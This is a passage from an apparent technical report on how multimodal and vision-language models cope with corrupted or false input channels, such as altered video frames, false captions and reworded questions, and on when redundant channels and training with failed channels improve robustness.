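For altered frames in kitchen videos, the estimate is 0.734 × 21.9 + 0.266 × 0 = 16.1, and the actual score was 16.8. For altered text in film reviews, the estimate is 65.7, and the actual score was 66.1. All nine results are within 5 points of their estimates. A system therefore gains little protection from extra channels unless they share information, so that one can replace another, and the system checks for disagreement between them, so that it can detect a fault.

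Cross-checking is harder for most vision-language models because they have only two channels, with no third to settle a disagreement. A model can learn to ignore obvious faults, such as a black frame or a burst of static, without comparing channels. But a false caption or a plausible but wrong passage has no obvious sign of error, so the model needs either some knowledge of which source is usually reliable or the option of saying that the two conflict.

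Training models with failed channels helped in almost every experiment that tried it, but it did not always protect them against other kinds of failure. When Qwen2.5-Omni was given false captions, earlier training on mismatched sounds raised its accuracy about what it saw from 37.8% to 91.9%, but its accuracy about what it heard rose only from 12.0% to 28.6%. When the researchers added a long stretch of random text, its accuracy on sounds was 34.8% before the training and 28.4% after. Developers therefore have to test for each failure they expect.

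The channels must also fail independently, and this matters most for reworded questions. If a model answers correctly when a train "leaves" at 9:40 but not when it "sets off" then, it has received the text intact but misinterpreted it. Reading the question aloud would add a channel, but the speech would contain the same words, so the model might well misinterpret both. A photograph of the timetable would be more independent and could confirm that the train leaves at 9:40, but it would not help the model interpret the question.
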